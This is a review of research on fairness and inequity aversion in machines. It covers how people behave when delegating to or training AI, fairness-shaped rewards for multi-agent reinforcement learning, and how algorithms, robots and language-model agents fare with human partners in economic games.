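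The driving experiments involved 1,225 people, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, said they had expected machines to make people more selfish. They explain the effect by saying that short-term rewards are less salient to people who plan ahead. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect persisted when participants could reprogramme their cars during the game, and that participants also adjusted their programs to how others behaved.

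*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when vehicles are programmed. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when their members delegated to agents, although participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people.

However, this effect does not always occur. De Melo and colleagues cite a negotiation study in which people made tougher demands through an agent than in person, and another in which the decisions people programmed were closer to what game theory prescribes for a selfish player. They also cite an experiment by Brandts and Charness on the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, in which deciding in advance made no difference. Ann's instructions for the running game might therefore be no more cooperative than her play.

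### People who know that they are training a machine

People also change their behaviour when they think a machine will learn from it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had people respond to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They told 110 participants that their answers would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training. The first group refused more offers of $1 to $3, but the two groups treated higher offers about the same.

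In a second experiment, with 339 people, Treiman and colleagues tested whether participants wanted a fairer AI only because they would meet it again. They told some participants that only other people would face the AI. These participants still refused more low offers than the control group, and about as many as those training an AI they would face themselves.

Refusing cost participants very little, because they received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. Turning down $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen and nothing otherwise. They might have refused less often with more money at stake. The researchers also did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants may have had quite different ideas about what they were teaching it.

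A later paper, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), makes it less likely that participants were thinking strategically. In its experiments, people trained an AI that would respond to offers in a later session. A strategic participant who expected to make those offers would have accepted low ones during training, both to earn money immediately and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. People refused low offers anyway, and the researchers conclude that they were relying on intuition.

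WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* reports that participants in related experiments kept up their changed behaviour after it was no longer needed. Kool, one of the researchers, warned that participants may not have felt much obligation to make AI fairer, and that the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

For *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) had people choose 30 times between two ways of dividing money between themselves and another person. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st decision for the same pair. Telling the choosers that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair did not make them less selfish, even when they would receive a share of what their counterpart in that pair earned. They became less selfish when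 there was a 50% chance that the algorithm's decision would give them the other person's payoff.

This does not directly contradict the ultimatum experiments, because everyone in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment was already training an algorithm. The tasks also differed. Refusing a low offer means standing up to someone who has been unfair, whereas a dictator who wants to set a good example has to give up an advantage. People may be more willing to teach a machine to reject unfair treatment than to treat others fairly.

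### Which choices should the machine learn from?

How a machine should learn what its partner considers fair depends on how it will use that information. If it needs to predict whether its partner, Ann, will cooperate in the next round, it should learn from what she does in similar rounds. If it will act for her, her instructions are better evidence of what she wants it to do, especially if she can see their likely results and revise the instructions.

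When Ann's instructions conflict with her behaviour, the machine should show her the conflict and ask which she wants it to follow. It should not assume that her instructions are her true preferences. By Harsanyi's test, those are what she would want after careful thought, and a stricter standard of fairness is not in itself a sign of careful thought. Programming and training both made people refuse more low offers, but de Melo and colleagues attribute the effect of programming to more careful thought, while Treiman and colleagues attribute the effect of training to intuition.

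The machine should also tell her when it is learning from her, and allow for how telling her changes her behaviour. Suppose that, once told, she wants to set a good example, and that this adds 1 point to the value of cooperating, whatever her β. In the worked example, the less fair type would then cooperate 50% of the time and the fairer type 82%. Seeing her cooperate once would raise the probability that she is the fairer type to 0.62, instead of 0.70. A machine that ignored her wish to teach it would overestimate her guilt, and might give her a draw when she would rather have won.

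## What changes when learning agents are given fairness preferences of their own?

The machines in the last section estimate how much Ann minds inequality and act on the estimate. Researchers who train groups of learning agents have mostly put a penalty for inequality into each agent's own reward instead, so that it loses points whenever its earnings differ from its partner's. The agent then has its own guilt and envy weights, although these only determine how much is subtracted from its reward.

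Giving a machine its own fairness preferences is different from having it serve a person who dislikes inequality. In the earlier choice between 6 for Ann and 12 for the machine, or 5 each, a machine with its own guilt weight β values the first option at 12 − 6β and the second at 5, so it picks the first for any β below 1. Ann prefers the second if her envy weight α is above 1/6. In the running game, an Ann who cares only about points wants to win 5–0. A machine with envy of its own values that outcome below zero and values mutual defection at 1, so it defects when she does.

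Researchers still often propose the first kind of machine as a step towards the second. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) suggests that training agents with a range of social preferences will help them adapt to people, whose preferences also vary.

### Comparing rewards that arrive at different times

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) began this line of work with *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, which turned Fehr and Schmidt's formula into a training reward. They first had to deal with the timing of rewards. In a one-shot game the players get their payoffs together, but in a simulated world one agent may eat an apple now and its neighbour may eat one a step later. Suppose two agents take turns, each earning 1 point at every second step. If they compare their latest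 rewards, they are always 1 point apart, just as they would be if one earned a point at every step and the other earned nothing.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals that fade over time. At each step, an agent's total becomes

e(now) = f · e(before) + r,

where r is its latest reward and f, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old rewards fade. With f = 0.9, the totals of two agents that take turns settle at about 5.3 and 4.7 and swap at each step. If one agent does all the eating, the totals settle at 10 and 0. Among N agents, agent i then learns from the reward

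uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over the other agents. Every agent can see all the totals.

The best results came from an α of 5 and a β of 0.05, which are far from Nunnari and Pozzi's averages for people (0.467 and 0.331), but the scales differ. A lead in a running total lasts for many steps, and the agent is penalised for it at each one. With f = 0.9, one extra point reduces the reward of an agent that is ahead by a total of about ten times β before it fades, so a β of 0.05 works more like 0.5. The researchers chose these weights because they worked well in training, not to match people's preferences.

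### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two simulated worlds that many later researchers have reused.

- In **Cleanup**, apples worth 1 point each grow in a field, but only while the water supply is clean enough. Waste builds up, and an agent has to leave the field to clear it, which earns nothing. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow.
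- In **Harvest**, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby. An empty spot with three or more apples around it regrows one with a probability of 5% per step. With one apple nearby the probability is 0.5%, and with none it is zero, so agents that strip an area destroy it for the rest of the episode.

In both worlds an agent can fine another, which costs the agent 1 point and its target 50.

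Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, guilt solved much of the problem. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleared large amounts of waste and the group collected many more apples. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but envy helped a lot even if only one agent had it, because that agent fined the others for taking too much.

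Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agents have to learn. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can shrink its lead fastest by clearing waste, which makes apples grow for the others to eat, and it soon discovers this by trial and error. In Harvest, it has to learn to leave apples alone, but guilt is a noisy signal because the agent's lead depends on the exact arrangement of the apples, which changes quickly. A fine, by contrast, comes just when an agent is overharvesting.

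Delaying the penalties for inequality eliminated the benefits. In these longer games, the damage from selfish behaviour appears much later, and a learning agent has trouble connecting it to the behaviour that caused it. The penalties therefore also serve as an early signal that the behaviour is harmful.

However, the envious groups in Harvest lost a huge number of points through fines. Each successful fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples.

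### Aiming for a ratio

McKee and colleagues built agents with a social value orientation, but not in the form x + w · y. Each agent aims for a particular ratio between the others' average reward and its own:

U = r − v · |target angle − actual angle|.

The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if the agent's reward equals the others' average, and 90° if the others get everything. The weight v sets the penalty for each degree of error.

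In the running game, an agent with a target of 45° values a 3–3 draw at 3 points and a 5–0 win at 5 − 45v. It therefore cooperates with a cooperator if v is at least 2/45, or about 0.044 points per degree. It also defects against a defector, so the 45° target works much like guilt and envy. A player who added her partner's points to her own would cooperate with defectors too.

The agents trained in populations of 30, with five drawn at a time to play Cleanup or a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations every agent had the same target, and in others the targets varied. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

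| Targets in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The altruists produced a lot but shared it very unequally. Each agent aimed for the others to have the apples, but some agents had to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while the rest did the work.

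McKee and colleagues credit diversity with avoiding this problem, but their comparison does not separate diversity from the average target. The only average at which they trained both uniform and mixed populations was 45°, where the totals were similar. The big improvement came at an average of 75°, where they had no uniform population, so strong but incomplete altruism might do just as well without variety. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets helped slightly in Harvest when the average was high, and had no clear effect in Cleanup.

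### Rewards that make agents share the work

A group that maximises its total reward can have one agent do all the cleaning while another eats. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, tried to prevent this by combining altruism and fairness in one formula. If x is the agent's own reward and y its partner's,

u = (a · x^ρ + (1 − a) · y^ρ)^(1/ρ).

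Here a is the weight on the agent's own reward, and lowering ρ increases the penalty for inequality. With equal weights, the formula ranks outcomes by the sum of the two payoffs when ρ is 1, by their product as ρ approaches 0, and by the worse-off party's payoff as ρ becomes very negative. A designer can therefore move gradually between three of the objectives compared earlier by changing ρ.

For Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set a to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. In the running game, these settings would make mutual cooperation worth 3 and exploiting a cooperator worth only 0.01. Against a defector, cooperating would be worth 0.84 and defecting 1, so the agent would narrowly prefer to defect.

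The agents apply the combined formula to the rewards that follow an action, not to past earnings. In a difficult version of Cleanup with two agents, where cleaning failed half the time, agents using the formula both cleaned in nine runs out of ten. When agents maximised their own reward, or the sum of both rewards, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every run. With Hughes and colleagues' penalties for inequity, both agents cleaned in only two runs. Pairs using the combined formula earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs maximising the sum and 0.14 for pairs with the inequity penalties. In further tests, putting more weight on the partner's reward increased the amount of cleaning, while lowering ρ mainly led the agents to share it more evenly.

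The formula also did best in Harvest, though Wei and colleagues ran each method there with only one random seed. Inequity-averse agents did worst, earning less than selfish ones, which is the opposite of what Hughes and colleagues found with five agents.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup on their objective, the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected rewards. By the end of training, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. A group that maximised the plain sum of expected rewards ate about 40, and only two of its agents learned to harvest.

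Training agents to maximise the group's total can produce a smaller total, because training may not find the outcome the objective ranks highest. An agent that learns from the group's total gets credit for apples it had nothing to do with, so it struggles to tell which of its own actions helped. Taking the logarithm of each agent's expected earnings, V, reduces this noise. The slope of log V is 1/V, so the training rule divides each agent's gain by its V. An extra apple for an agent that expects 2 counts ten times as much as one for an agent that expects 20.

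In a separate comparison, the agents did best when they gave the others' logarithms a weight of 0.7, and worst with full weight. Xu and colleagues have not proved that the training converges to an equilibrium. They also point out that apples grew back fast enough for seven agents, so the method has not been tested under real scarcity.

### Partners whose rewards are hidden

All these agents can observe one another's rewards, but a machine cannot observe Ann's. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns from its own experience which events bring rewards, then uses this to estimate the others' rewards. If eating an apple earned it a point, it estimates that a neighbour that eats an apple also gets a point.

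The researchers tried the estimates with inequity aversion and with plain benevolence, which adds the others' average earnings to the agent's objective. These are results for five agents in Cleanup:

| Agents | Total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolent, see true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolent, use estimates | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity-averse, see true rewards | 964 | 96 |
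| Inequity-averse, use estimates and look ahead | 1,353 | 252 |

The fairer results with estimated rewards than with true ones may not be due to the estimates alone, because both comparisons involve a second change. The benevolent agents in the third row used the estimates to adjust the size of each learning step. When they added the estimates to the reward instead, the poorest agent again got nothing. The inequity-averse agents in the last row also looked ahead, counting what each agent was likely to earn next, so an agent that had just cleaned did not seem poor when apples were about to grow. Without looking ahead, they collected about half as much, which was less than the agents that saw true rewards.

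Looking ahead can also backfire. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that looked ahead collected nothing when they had no memory and could see only a small window around themselves. Benevolent agents did about as well as before.

In Harvest, inequity-averse agents that saw true rewards averaged a total of −1,935, because in some runs they kept fining one another. The same formula had led Hughes and colleagues' agents to police overharvesting out of envy, but it can evidently also lead agents to punish one another repeatedly.

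Mohamed and colleagues also tested whether agents would take turns at an unpleasant job. In a game called Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. Successful groups reached the maximum total of 17, but the same three agents pulled the lever every time. The researchers then gave each agent a record of past earnings and reduced its rewards if it had been ahead. The agents began to share the job, but the total fell by about a quarter because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was.

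The method assumes that others value what the agent values. To test this, the researchers made apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents in Cleanup. Self-referenced agents could not detect the difference, but agents that saw true rewards did not act on it either. The two agents that gained more from apples ate about as many as the rest. Ann would be a harder case, because she may care about things that earn the machine nothing, such as rest. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that a model of the agent's own reward cannot cover this, and suggest combining it with inferences from the other party's behaviour.

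### A guilt weight taken from people

Designers usually choose the weight an agent gives to guilt by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it using data from 40 people who made choices in a brain scanner. The participants chose between a safe payoff and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. The weight is how much more their happiness fell after a partner's bad result when they, rather than the partner, had made the choice.

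Mehta and Shah call the weight "neurally grounded", but they calculated it from the happiness ratings, not the brain images. Their estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39. A 95% interval would run from about −13 to 16, so the data don't establish that the weight is even positive. The units also don't match, since the estimate measures happiness points per bad result, while the agents lose 1.118 payoff points for each point their partner falls short of the lottery's average.

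Two agents then learned to play a similar game. With this guilt weight, they chose the safe payoff 46% of the time, close to the human rate of 48%. With weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, they chose it 10%, 15% and 40% of the time. But the researchers trained each version only once and tried no weight above 1.118, so a somewhat higher one might have matched people equally well. People may also choose the safe payoff because they dislike risk, in which case a guilt weight that reproduces their choices is too high.

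### Fairness in the play of language models

Language models can act as if they had fairness preferences without anyone adding a penalty to their reward. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro play repeated games. In one, two firms each choose how much to produce, and each earns its quantity multiplied by the difference between 15 and their combined quantity. In equilibrium each produces 5 and earns 25, but each would earn about 28 if both produced 3.75.

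The researchers describe an agent's play as maximising

own profit + θ · (other's profit) − (γ/2) · (difference in quantities)²,

where they interpret θ as trust and γ as inequity aversion. In one game, both agents began at 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, which implies a θ of 0.4, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75, which implies a θ of 1. The researchers then made the opponent raise its output to 5.625, and the agent responded with 5. They interpret this as θ falling to 0 and γ rising to 1. When the opponent cut its output to 2.5, the agent went back to 3.75.

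The evidence for inequity aversion here is weak. Each round gives only one quantity from which to infer two weights, so the researchers had to assume a value for one to calculate the other. A purely selfish agent would have responded to a quantity of 5.625 with about 4.69, and choosing 5 instead reduced the agent's profit of 22 by only about 0.1. Cooperation also faded towards the end, with θ falling to 0.6 in the ninth round and 0 in the tenth, which suggests fear of retaliation more than concern for the other's profit.

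The agents' behaviour also depended on their instructions. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit settled at the equilibrium. In the other game, which involved bidding for a shared resource, the prompt for cooperative play included an explanation of how everyone could gain from low bids and instructions to match cooperation and punish exploitation. Some of the apparent fairness may therefore have come from the prompt.

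### Payoffs on different scales

Most of these methods compare agents' rewards directly, which can go wrong if some agents start with an advantage. *Fairness over Equality* gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers.

| | Second prisoner cooperates | Second prisoner defects |
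|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First prisoner defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The first prisoner is always ahead, even when he cooperates and the other defects. If his guilt parameter β is at least 1/3, he cooperates whatever the other does, because cooperating narrows the gap. The second prisoner is always behind, so envy gives him another reason to defect. Inequity aversion therefore leads the first prisoner to cooperate and the second to exploit him. Without the extra five years, mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium if both prisoners had a β of at least 1/3.

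To fix this, the paper rescales each agent's earnings to run from 0 for its worst result to 1 for its best. Both prisoners then get 0.67 from mutual cooperation and 0.33 from mutual defection, and the guilt formula can again be used to tell who has exploited whom. In longer games, the agents rescale using the highest and lowest running totals they have had so far.

Rescaling helps an agent recognise cooperation, but it hides the original advantage. If Ben always starts far ahead of Ann, that advantage may be what she considers unfair. A machine that serves her would also need the unscaled amounts, and would still have to find out how she compares them.

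### Partners that do not share the preference

Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", because guilt led to cooperation only when most of the group had it. An inequity-averse player in the running game can defect against a defector. But in Cleanup, an agent can't respond to one free rider without hurting itself, because if it stops cleaning, it and every other cooperator lose apples. Wei and colleagues' agents seldom fined free riders.

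People may well be the selfish partners in such a group, since von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis found that people feel little or no guilt towards a machine whose earnings go to nobody.

All the agents above learned and played with copies of themselves or with other programs, although researchers have tested other agents with human partners in a simulated game called Coins. Agents that learn together can settle into fixed roles, as McKee and colleagues' altruists did when a few of them ate while the others worked. An agent that had learned to eat in such a group might leave all the cleaning to Ann, even though its reward formula gave weight only to her rewards.

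## How have machines that take fairness into account done with human partners?

A machine that cooperates with copies of itself may still fail to cooperate with people. Researchers have tested several machines with both kinds of partner, beginning with an algorithm that treats an even split as one of several possible deals.

### An algorithm that looks for a deal

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) first had 25 algorithms play one another in repeated games where two players each choose between two moves. They ranked the algorithms on six measures in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. One algorithm, S++, came first or second on every measure at every length. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat did well in prisoner's dilemmas but not in the full set of games.

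S++ tries to maximise its own points. It first works out which deals are possible. It gives its own points a weight ω and its partner's points a weight 1 − ω, finds the outcome with the highest weighted total, and repeats this for other values of ω. In the running game, ω = 0.9 gives the machine 5 points and Ann 0, ω = 0.5 gives them 3 each, and ω = 0.1 gives the machine 0 and Ann 5. Alternating between two of these outcomes gives three more deals, in which the machine and Ann average 4 and 1.5, 2.5 each, or 1.5 and 4. S++ keeps five deals, including the most equal one.

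S++ has two strategies for each deal. One plays its part in the deal. The other also punishes a partner who breaks the deal, until breaking it has left her worse off. Suppose the deal is 3–3 and Ann defects once, earning 5. If the machine defects in the next round, she earns at most 1, for a total of 6, the same as for cooperating twice. The machine therefore defects once more, which leaves her with at most 7 instead of 9, and then offers the deal again. S++ has three other strategies, one of which learns the best response to whatever the partner has been doing.

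To choose among its 13 strategies, S++ keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff it thinks it can achieve. It considers only strategies that could earn at least that much. After following one for m rounds, it updates the level:

new aspiration = λᵐ · old aspiration + (1 − λᵐ) · average payoff in those rounds,

where λ is between 0 and 1. Say the aspiration starts at 4, λᵐ is 0.9, and the pair are stuck in mutual defection. The aspiration falls to 3.7, 3.43, 3.19 and then 2.97, at which point the 3–3 deal is good enough to try. S++ may well end up with an even split, but only because it has given up on getting more.

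This was not enough for consistent cooperation with people. In four games of at least 50 rounds, S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. The researchers counted a round as cooperative if it matched the Nash bargaining solution. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

Crandall and colleagues then let the algorithm exchange messages with its partner and called the result S#. Each strategy is a plan that a person can understand, so S# can announce which one it is following. At the start of a round, it picks messages from a fixed list to propose a deal, threaten punishment, praise its partner or forgive her. If she proposes a deal that meets its aspiration, it considers only strategies consistent with that deal. It gives less weight to her proposals if she repeatedly fails to keep to them, and it stops sending messages if she keeps ignoring its proposals.

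The three user studies of S# involved 220 people and 472 repeated games. In the last one, 66 people played chicken, a prisoner's dilemma and a turn-taking game through a screen that hid whether the partner was a person or S#. Without messages, neither two people nor a person and S# cooperated often. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair.

Two copies of S# playing each other did even better. People often stopped cooperating after they had started, which nearly always cost them money, and many broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that if people had kept cooperating once they started and had kept their promises, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S#.

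Participants took S# for a human about as often as they did each other, although S# sent more threats and hateful messages and people sent more praise. The study therefore shows how people treat a partner who might be human. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, people cooperated less when they were told that their partner was a machine.

### A robot that held out for too much

Some of the same researchers tried to find out why the algorithm did so badly when it could not talk. In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) used a game called the Block Dilemma. It has nine blocks of different shapes and colours, each marked with a value in cents. Two players take turns picking blocks until each has three. A player whose blocks all share a colour, all share a shape, or have nothing in common earns their total value. A player with any other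 combination loses a quarter of the total, so one whose blocks are worth 80 cents loses 20 cents.

There are two fair ways to play. Each player can take a modest set in every round, which needs little coordination. Or the players can take turns, with one getting the valuable squares and the other the triangles, then swapping in the next round. Both get more by taking turns, but the player who gives up the squares first has to trust the other to do the same in the next round.

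Taking turns is also fair only over several rounds. In the running game, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points. If one of them has the average α and β that Nunnari and Pozzi found and compares scores after every round, exploiting is worth about 3.3 to her and being exploited about −2.3. Her average is 0.5, less than the 1 she would get from constant mutual defection. If she instead compares totals after every second round, they are equal and she gets the full 2.5.

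Whiting and colleagues first watched 20 pairs of people play 15 rounds for money. Ten pairs had to stay silent, and none of them settled into taking turns. They mostly took modest sets and earned an average of $0.67 each per round. The other ten pairs could talk, and they averaged $1.08. Many of them took turns, some from the first round. Talking helped people notice that taking turns paid more, and it let them agree on who would go first. In one pair, the first player kept the squares for several rounds, and the two began taking turns after the second player threatened to retaliate and then did.

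Pairs of machines running S# often took turns even when they could not talk, and they almost never settled for modest sets. The researchers then had 45 people play against a robot arm with a face on a screen, which picked its blocks using S#. The combinations usually turned out like this:

| | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | Modest sets for both | Taking turns |
| Two machines | Taking turns | Taking turns |
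| A person and a machine | Fighting, so that both lose money | Taking turns |

In the robot experiment, the person could always speak to the robot using a list of set phrases. The conditions differed in whether the robot announced its plans and whether it showed feelings and awareness of its surroundings. When it did neither, the pair cooperated in only about 25% of rounds. In each of the other three conditions, they cooperated more than twice as often. People earned $0.76 a round when the robot announced its plans and $0.46 when it did not, while the robot earned $1.04 and $0.76 respectively.

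The aspiration rule explains much of the fighting. Modest sets earn less than S#'s initial aspiration level, so it first tries to take turns or keep the squares for itself, and considers modest sets only after these attempts have failed for a while. Both attempts can look like a grab for the best blocks to a person who cannot tell what the robot is planning. Of the 45 participants, 36 proposed taking turns or agreed to it at some point, but only 12 proposed it first. When the robot gave no signals, three of the eight people who raised the idea got it to take turns, compared with 23 of 28 when it gave signals of either kind.

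People's attitudes to robots do not seem to be the main cause. In a final study, ten people faced a human opponent who was secretly following the algorithm's instructions, with no talking allowed. They fought significantly more than silent pairs of ordinary players. They also cooperated less, although with so few pairs that difference was only borderline significant.

The robot also tended to propose one-sided deals. In 12 of the 22 games in which it could announce its plans, it proposed that it should always get the squares. People proposed this for themselves in four. Over all conditions, the robot averaged $0.90 a round and its partners $0.61. People were better off with a robot that talked than with a silent one, but they still did not get an equal share.

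Whiting and colleagues conclude that a machine should weigh risk and fairness as well as efficiency. It could accept the safer deal that people prefer or make the better deal seem less risky. They tested only one game and one algorithm, and a machine with a lower starting aspiration might have had less conflict with its human partner.

### Agents that people chose to play with again

Besides cooperation, another measure of how a machine does with people is whether they want it as a partner. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) studied this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, using the game of Coins. Two players, each assigned a colour, move around a small room where coins of both colours keep appearing. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, that player loses 2. Each player always gains by taking the nearest coin, but the pair do best if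 both take only their own colour.

The agents learned by playing against copies of themselves. Each maximised

U = own reward · cos θ + partner's reward · sin θ.

The angle θ is the agent's social value orientation. An agent with θ = 0° is selfish, and one with θ = 45° maximises the sum of both players' rewards. For the 45° agent, taking the partner's coin is worth 0.71 · (1 − 2) = −0.71, so it learns to leave the coin alone. This objective is simpler than the one in McKee's earlier work, where a 45° agent aimed for equal rewards. The agents here have no preference for equality and no reason to retaliate. The researchers also made a clumsy version of each agent, which replaced half its moves with random ones.

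In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds with the four agents, with each point worth 10 cents. They rated each agent's warmth and competence and said which of two agents they preferred. The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points. In the third, 301 people each played one round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone.

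Agents that counted both players' points seemed much warmer to people than selfish agents did. In the third study, they averaged 2.1 for warmth on a scale from 0 to 4, while the selfish agents averaged 0.8. McKee and colleagues then used R² to compare how well two things predicted people's preferences. R² measures how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, from 0 to 1, though the third study used a different version of it from the first two.

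| | Study 1: stated preference | Study 2: stated preference | Study 3: choice to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² using the person's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| R² using perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Each extra point of warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose to play with the agent again, and warmth still mattered after controlling for the score. Competence made no clear difference to that choice. In the first two studies, people slightly preferred agents that seemed less competent, perhaps partly because a clumsy selfish agent steals fewer coins.

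It is less clear that warmth is separate from payoff. The screen showed the last three coins anyone had picked up but no running score, so people had to judge how much an agent was lowering their score, and their warmth ratings probably reflect that judgement. The score also depends on how well the person found coins, so a stricter test would compare warmth with the points the agent itself took from the person or left for them.

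Some participants said they felt guilty about exploiting the kinder agents. One wrote that an agent had been too nice: "It made me feel bad so I tried not to take many points". Others were furious with the selfish agents, and one wanted to erase an agent from the game. These are anecdotes, but McKee and colleagues point out that they conflict with earlier findings that people do not feel guilty about exploiting machines, and leave the conflict for later research. One difference is that people in Coins spent a minute watching a character move around and lose its coins, whereas people in a one-shot game only pick an option.

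### A bargaining agent picked for fairness

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of fair and competitive machines in bargaining. As in Chawla and colleagues' experiment, two sides divided books, hats and balls, each without knowing how much the other valued each item, but they made offers from menus instead of chatting. They had up to ten turns and two minutes to agree.

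The agents trained without any data from people. The researchers built up a population of strategies, training each new one to do well against a mixture of earlier ones. During a negotiation, an agent estimates its partner's private values and which of the known strategies she is using. It then simulates several hundred ways the talks could go and makes the offer that leads to the best results. The designer decides whether "best" means the agent's own points, its own points with a penalty for inequality, the sum of both sides' points, or their product.

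Li and colleagues picked two competitive agents, one cooperative agent and one fair agent from more than 100 such agents, based on how they played against one another. They added a simpler agent that had learned by playing itself and did not simulate anything. Then 129 people played 547 games against these five agents, and another 217 people played 483 games among themselves, all for 10 cents a point.

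| Agent | How it scored simulated results | Person's points | Agent's points | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learner | No simulations | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | Own points, with a penalty for inequality | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | Own points | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | Product of both sides' points | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | Product of both sides' points | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

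Two people playing each other averaged 6.93 points each. Only the fair agent's games had a comparable average (95% interval 6.34 to 7.01). The cooperative agent's games came close, and the difference between the two agents could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues gave the label "fair" to the agent whose games against other agents ended with the smallest gaps in points, but during a negotiation it tried to maximise the product. The agent that explicitly penalised inequality was one of the competitive pair, and it did worst, both for itself and for its partners. Against people, the fair agent finished an average of 1.41 points behind, the largest average gap of the five, while the inequality-penalising agent had the smallest. An average can be small even when individual games have large gaps in opposite directions, so that agent's games may have been less equal than this suggests. The fair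 agent seems to have succeeded by finding good trades and letting people have most of the benefit.

An owner might prefer the simple learner to the fair agent. If Ben collected the agent's points, he would get about half a point more per game from the simple learner, although that difference may be due to chance. Ann would get about one and a half points less per game with the simple learner.

The comparison with human pairs probably makes the agents look better than they were. The researchers left out games that ran out of time before the players reached a deal, which made up 15.2% of the games against agents and 6.3% of those between people. But some of the games against agents may have run out of time only because the agents waited about ten seconds before each reply.

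### Language models told to be fair

The largest of these experiments used agents that could hold a conversation. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities for *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Each student played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every round, so they had nothing to gain from building a reputation. Before each choice, the two players sent each other two messages in their own words.

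The partners were either other students or agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The agents differed only in the persona their prompts described.

- The **selfish** agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The **cooperative** agent tried to maximise the joint outcome.
- The **fair** agent disliked inequality and balanced its own interest against the joint interest, with a slight preference for its own.

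All three had the same instructions for reasoning about the game, and none was told to cooperate, defect, or make or break promises. Half the students knew whether they were playing humans or "intelligent machines", while the other half knew only that a partner might be either. That made eight groups of 144.

When students knew what their partners were, they cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other students, so there was no sign of a machine penalty. The difference was about 0.1 standard deviations, though the groups were too small to rule out a gap of around 0.3. They cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agents (by 0.52 standard deviations) and even less with the selfish ones (by 0.97). The main results were the same when students did not know what their partners were.

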